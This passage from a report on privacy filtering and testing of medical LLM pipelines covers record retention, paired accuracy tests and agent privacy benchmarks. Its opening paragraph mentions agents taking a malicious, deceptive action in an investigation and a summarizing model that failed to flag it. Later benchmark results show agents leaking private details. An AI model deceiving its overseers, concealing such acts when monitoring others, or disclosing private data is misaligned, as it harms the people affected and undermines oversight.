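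Having more records than people can read is also a problem. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. About 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident it could detect lying. A model from another developer might have been safer, at least for checking a sample of the summaries.

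Ordinary deletion could easily have ruined the investigation. The agents began the relevant test runs on 7 July, and the period under study ended on 13 July. A strict 30-day limit would have erased the last of these records on 12 August, three days before the third visit began. OpenAI's limits for customers' data did not apply to these internal tests, but a company investigating misuse by a customer could easily lose the records it needs in this way.

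### A storage plan

A hospital that uses a model to sort referral letters could keep four separate stores, linked by case codes instead of patients' names.

| Store | Contents | Default period | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Time, versions of the model and filter, the label, the nurse's decision | Six months | The team that runs the system |
| Sealed originals | The exact text the model received, its full answer and a reference to the unfiltered letter | 30 days | Two approved investigators acting together |
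| Group data | Ethnicity, sex and disability, where patients have agreed to give them | Until the next bias audit is complete | A separate statistics unit, which releases only totals |
| Access log | Who opened which record, when and why | Two years | An auditor outside the other teams |

The event log contains no text from the letters, so keeping it for six months poses relatively little privacy risk. The sealed store has to include the filtered copy so that an investigator can see what the filter removed. It doesn't have to include the full letter if the letter is already in the patient's medical record. The hospital can instead store a digital fingerprint of the letter, a short code that will no longer match the letter if anyone changes the text.

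Software should copy each case into the sealed store as soon as the model answers, and the model should be unable to change or delete anything there. People whose actions the access log records should likewise be unable to change or delete its entries.

Events such as a complaint, a nurse reversing the label, or a patient's unexpected return to hospital should automatically pause the 30-day deletion. A named person then decides when to close the case, and deletion resumes. Without such a person, flagged cases tend to stay on file indefinitely.

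The hospital should also keep a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose it receives 1,000 letters a month, flags 20, and keeps those and a random 10 of the rest for two years. At any time it will hold about 1,700 cases: 1,000 recent ones, 480 flagged ones and 240 from the sample. If it kept everything for two years, it would hold 24,000.

Thirty days may be too short to keep the sealed records of unflagged cases. A patient with untreated malaria will probably be back within days, but a missed cancer may take months to show, and by then the record will be gone. The hospital should look at how long past errors took to surface and set the period for each type of referral accordingly.

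The hospital should also set terms for outside investigators before it needs to bring any in. Investigators should be able to draw their own random sample of records, as METR did when it traced the 100 messages, and to say publicly what kind of information the hospital withheld. An access log can reveal who is under investigation, so it should also use case codes, and investigators should see only the entries for the cases they are studying.

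## Testing the pipeline with and without the removed data

A hospital that has kept its original letters for investigators may also be able to use them to measure how much its privacy filter harms the model's answers. It runs each letter through the model in full and in minimized form, then compares the two answers for each case. If the filter makes 20 answers wrong and corrects 20 others, overall accuracy stays the same, and only the case-by-case comparison shows which 20 patients were worse off.

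The hospital could run the test like this:

1. Draw cases at random from real work. Put rare but important cases, such as fevers after travel, in a separate set so that they don't distort the average.
2. Have clinicians decide the right answers from the full records before they see any model's answers.
3. Run the full text through the model twice to see how often its answers change by themselves.
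4. Run the minimized text with the same model version, instructions and tools. If the hospital also uses routing or summaries to minimize data, include them in this run.

The second full run matters because a model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran benchmarks on an unchanged model with random sampling switched off. About 1.3% of answers still changed between right and wrong, and up to 2.8% did on different hardware or software. At those rates, a test of 400 letters would show 5 to 11 changes that the filter didn't cause.

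### Using full records lawfully

Testing with full records is a use of personal data. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered such a use in *Digi* (2022), where a Hungarian internet provider had copied customer data into a database for testing and fixing errors. Digital Policy Alert reports that the court found this use compatible with the GDPR's purpose limitation, but held that the provider could not keep the database after finishing the tests and corrections. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* explains that the provider needed to correct the errors to carry out its customers' contracts, which linked the tests to the original purpose of collecting the data.

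A hospital testing its own triage system could make a similar argument. But *Digi* concerned ordinary customer data, and processing health data also requires a specific exception under the GDPR.

The ruling is less helpful if the full letters would have to go to the company the filter is meant to keep them from. The hospital could run both versions of the letters on a strong model on its own servers, although the result might not hold for the company's model. If it can't do that, it needs synthetic cases.

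Synthetic cases are good for testing known risks. A clinician can write two letters that differ only in a trip to Mozambique and check whether the filtered copies still lead to different answers. But people writing such letters include details they already know are important, so the letters rarely reveal a risk that nobody has thought of. Synthetic letters also tend to lack the scanning errors, odd abbreviations and contradictions of real files. A clinician allowed to see the full records can find some of these problems without sending anything to a model, by reading a sample of real letters beside their filtered copies.

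### McNemar's test on 400 cases

Suppose a hospital tests 400 letters. The model is right on 360 with the full text and 332 with the minimized text.

| | Minimized: right | Minimized: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: right | 324 | 36 | 360 |
| Full: wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 332 | 68 | 400 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 83%. To judge whether this could be chance, McNemar's test uses only the 44 cases where the result changed, which are 36 losses and 8 gains:

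(36 − 8)² / (36 + 8) = 784 / 44 = 17.8

If the filter made no difference to accuracy, each changed case would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and the probability of at least 36 losses in 44 changed cases would be about 1 in 80,000. The "continuity correction" given in some textbooks lowers the statistic to 16.6 but does not change the conclusion.

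The size of the drop matters more than the test statistic. Its 95% confidence interval is

0.07 ± 1.96 × √((0.11 − 0.07²) / 400) = 0.07 ± 0.032

where 0.11 is the share of cases that changed. The drop is therefore 7 points, give or take 3.2.

If the hospital had used different letters for the two versions, the margin would have been 4.7 points, and reducing it to 3.2 would have taken about 2.2 times as many letters per version. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from paired tests, which reduced the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons of models.

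### Why the average can hide the harm

A drop of 7 points could consist of small delays or of missed emergencies. To find out, the hospital can take each of the 36 lost cases, restore one thing at a time (the dates, the links between mentions, a standing rule, the stronger model) and run the case again. Clinicians then rate as serious any error that could have delayed necessary treatment. The results might look like this:

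| Cause | Lost cases | Serious |
|---|---|---|
| Removed date | 13 | 9 |
| Broken link between people or events | 10 | 3 |
| Standing rule lost from a summary | 5 | 4 |
| Router chose a weaker model | 5 | 1 |
| None found, answer varies between runs | 3 | 0 |

Removed dates cause about a third of the losses but more than half of the serious ones, so the hospital should fix them first.

The losses may also fall mainly on one group. Suppose 40 of the 400 patients had recently travelled:

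| Patients | Right, full text | Lost | Gained | Right, minimized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent travellers (40) | 36 (90%) | 12 | 0 | 24 (60%) |
| Everyone else (360) | 324 (90%) | 24 | 8 | 308 (86%) |

Accuracy falls by 30 percentage points for travellers and by about 4 for everyone else. Among travellers, 12 cases went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right. If the filter made no difference for them, the probability of that result would be 1 in 4,096.

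A hospital that checks many groups will eventually find a bad result by chance. Kübler and colleagues, who used benchmark tasks as their groups, account for this by simulating coin tosses for every group and counting how often the worst simulated result is at least as bad as the worst real one. One compressed version of a Llama model lost only 0.11 points overall, which could easily have been chance, but a worst-task result as bad as its own would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

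Small groups have the opposite problem, because even a large difference may not be statistically significant. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) found a 14.3-point gap between two models given incomplete context that was not statistically significant. Even four losses and no gains would happen by chance one time in 16. A hospital shouldn't treat "no significant difference" in a small group as evidence of safety, and should collect more cases from that group.

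Gains in performance are worth examining too. Deußer and colleagues found that four of five models scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, after a filter replaced names with pseudonyms. They suggest the names had triggered false associations.

Other gains aren't real. In a medical question from the same study, the filter hid three of the four answer options, and the model chose the remaining one. Deußer and colleagues count this as a lucky correct answer, but their reference answer is a different option, so the result looks like a scoring error.

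### What to measure besides accuracy

If the model had answered "travel history missing" in 20 of the 36 lost cases, a nurse could have dealt with those 20, but accuracy would still be 83%. The hospital should therefore record several other measures for the same pipeline:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Confident errors | Wrong answers that express no doubt |
| Abstentions | Cases the model declined, separating those that lacked a needed fact from those that didn't |
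| Planted standing rules | Rules that survive each summary, and rules the agent then follows |
| Planted errors | Deliberately wrong answers that reviewers catch, with full and with filtered text |
| Requests for withheld fields | How often the model asks, and how often the field changes its answer |
| Re-identification | People whom a test attacker names correctly from the minimized text |
| Over-redaction | Terms the task needs that the filter removed |

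The planted errors would show how much reviewers' performance depends on the facts they can see, which is a gap in the research on human oversight. The hospital should plant the errors only in closed cases, so that nobody acts on them.

*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) provides a simple way to count over-redaction by scoring each tool on the business terms it keeps as well as the identifiers it catches. CIRE measures something similar for medical text.

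Re-identification is the hardest to test. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, had three AI models with web search try to name the people in 53 real interview transcripts. The models identified 26, 27 and 40 of them when the transcripts were redacted with Presidio, and between zero and seven when the transcripts were rewritten with the best versions of the researchers' own method.

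The researchers had selected these 53 from 1,250 transcripts because a similar attack had already worked on the originals. The results therefore show how well each method protects people who are exposed, but can't be used to estimate how common exposure is. The spread from 26 to 40 is a good reason to follow their advice to use several attackers. A hospital should try this only on synthetic records or with patients' consent, since a model that searches the web sends details from the text to a search engine.

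If the pipeline includes agents, checking their final answers isn't enough. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tests what agents collect and finds that they often fetch sensitive information they don't need, even when none of it appears in the answer. *AgentLeak* (2026) lists the few fields each task requires and looks for leaks in seven places, including shared memory and messages between agents.

### Measuring privacy and task success together

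The hospital has to measure privacy and task success in the same runs, because an agent can avoid leaking data by doing nothing. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) measured both on 246 tasks in working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. In one task, an agent had to comment on a proposed code change using a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. A program checked whether the agent had completed the task, and a model checked each action for unnecessary private details.

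With the standard setup, most agents leaked such details in 12% to 46% of tasks. Models seemed more careful when the researchers only asked them whether a disclosure was appropriate, so a questionnaire can't replace testing the agent on tasks.

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, tested agents in 125 simulated workplace scenarios. Each normally contained four facts that the recipient needed and four that the agent should withhold. These are the results for five of the nine models:

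| Model | Scenarios with a leak | Needed facts passed on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, but it also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. These models are no longer current, the scenarios were synthetic, and the model that judged disclosures agreed with people only 83% to 91% of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

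### Choosing a point on the plot

A designer can plot such results with privacy risk on one axis and error on the other. In this table, Grok-3 is a poor choice because Kimi-K2 leaked in fewer scenarios and passed on more of the needed facts. Among the other four models, those that leaked less also left out more of the needed facts. Economists call such a set of options the Pareto front.

A hospital can plot its filter settings in the same way. Suppose its current filter leads to errors on 17% of letters, and a test attacker identifies 1 in 100 synthetic patients. A setting that keeps the country and the number of days since travel reduces errors to 11%, but the attacker identifies 3 in 100. If clinicians will accept at most 12% errors, the hospital should choose the second setting and limit who can see the letters. It should also set a separate limit on serious errors in each group, because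 the average error rate could hide the harm to travellers.

Li, Wen and Li put privacy first and consider usefulness only to break ties. This makes sense for transcripts that researchers will publish, because nobody can withdraw them afterward, but the rule should also require a minimum level of usefulness. In their tests, a method that randomly replaced words kept attackers from identifying anyone at its strictest setting, but it preserved 0% of the useful information measured.

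Merging the two scores would hide which side had failed. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would combine harmless facts into a sensitive conclusion. For example, an agent preparing an expense report might infer from a lunch, a recruiter's contact card and a web search that an employee is job hunting, and tell the employee's manager.

The agents completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked in 88.6%. Their "H-score", the harmonic mean of the completion rate and the share of tasks without a leak, was 20.4. An agent that completed only 11.4% of the tasks and leaked in 2% would get the same score, but it would need to get better at completing tasks rather than at protecting privacy. Qiao and colleagues also report the two rates separately.

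Counting the tasks that an agent completes without a leak is more informative, as long as the separate rates are reported too. Cheong and colleagues gave web agents the same form-filling tasks with either a complete summary of the user's details or a summary missing one required field. The website encouraged oversharing in both cases. Removing the field made the agents less useful and less private. Task success fell from 59% to 41%, and success without unauthorized disclosure fell from 31% to 10%.

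Published benchmarks can't replace a hospital's own test. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, found that every benchmark it covered tests only one part of a system, such as its memory or its tools. An error that starts in the filter and gets worse in a summary would show up only in a test of the whole pipeline.

### When to repeat the test

The hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the redaction tool or the prompt that writes summaries. It can't assume that a stronger model will handle missing details better. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* found that stronger models tolerated more removal, but in the tests by Deußer and colleagues, the strongest models' scores fell the most. Qwen2.5-72B's average score fell by 6.9 points, while the weakest model, Teuken-7B, dropped by only 2.3, partly because it started with a lower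 score.

A change in how the model runs can also affect its score. Kübler and colleagues found that a compressed version of a large Llama model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original, apparently because of a bug in the software that ran it. The re-identification test also needs repeating when stronger attackers appear, even if the hospital has changed nothing.

Repeat tests can use fewer cases. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Dropping these would nearly halve the number of questions and keep most of the cases that reveal a decline. This works best for small updates, because a new redaction tool may break cases that the old one did not.

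Under *Digi*, a European hospital can't keep its test copy of the full letters for the next round of testing. It can draw a new sample each time instead. For every serious failure, it can also write a synthetic version with different personal details but the same missing fact, then keep that version and test the pipeline on it after every change.
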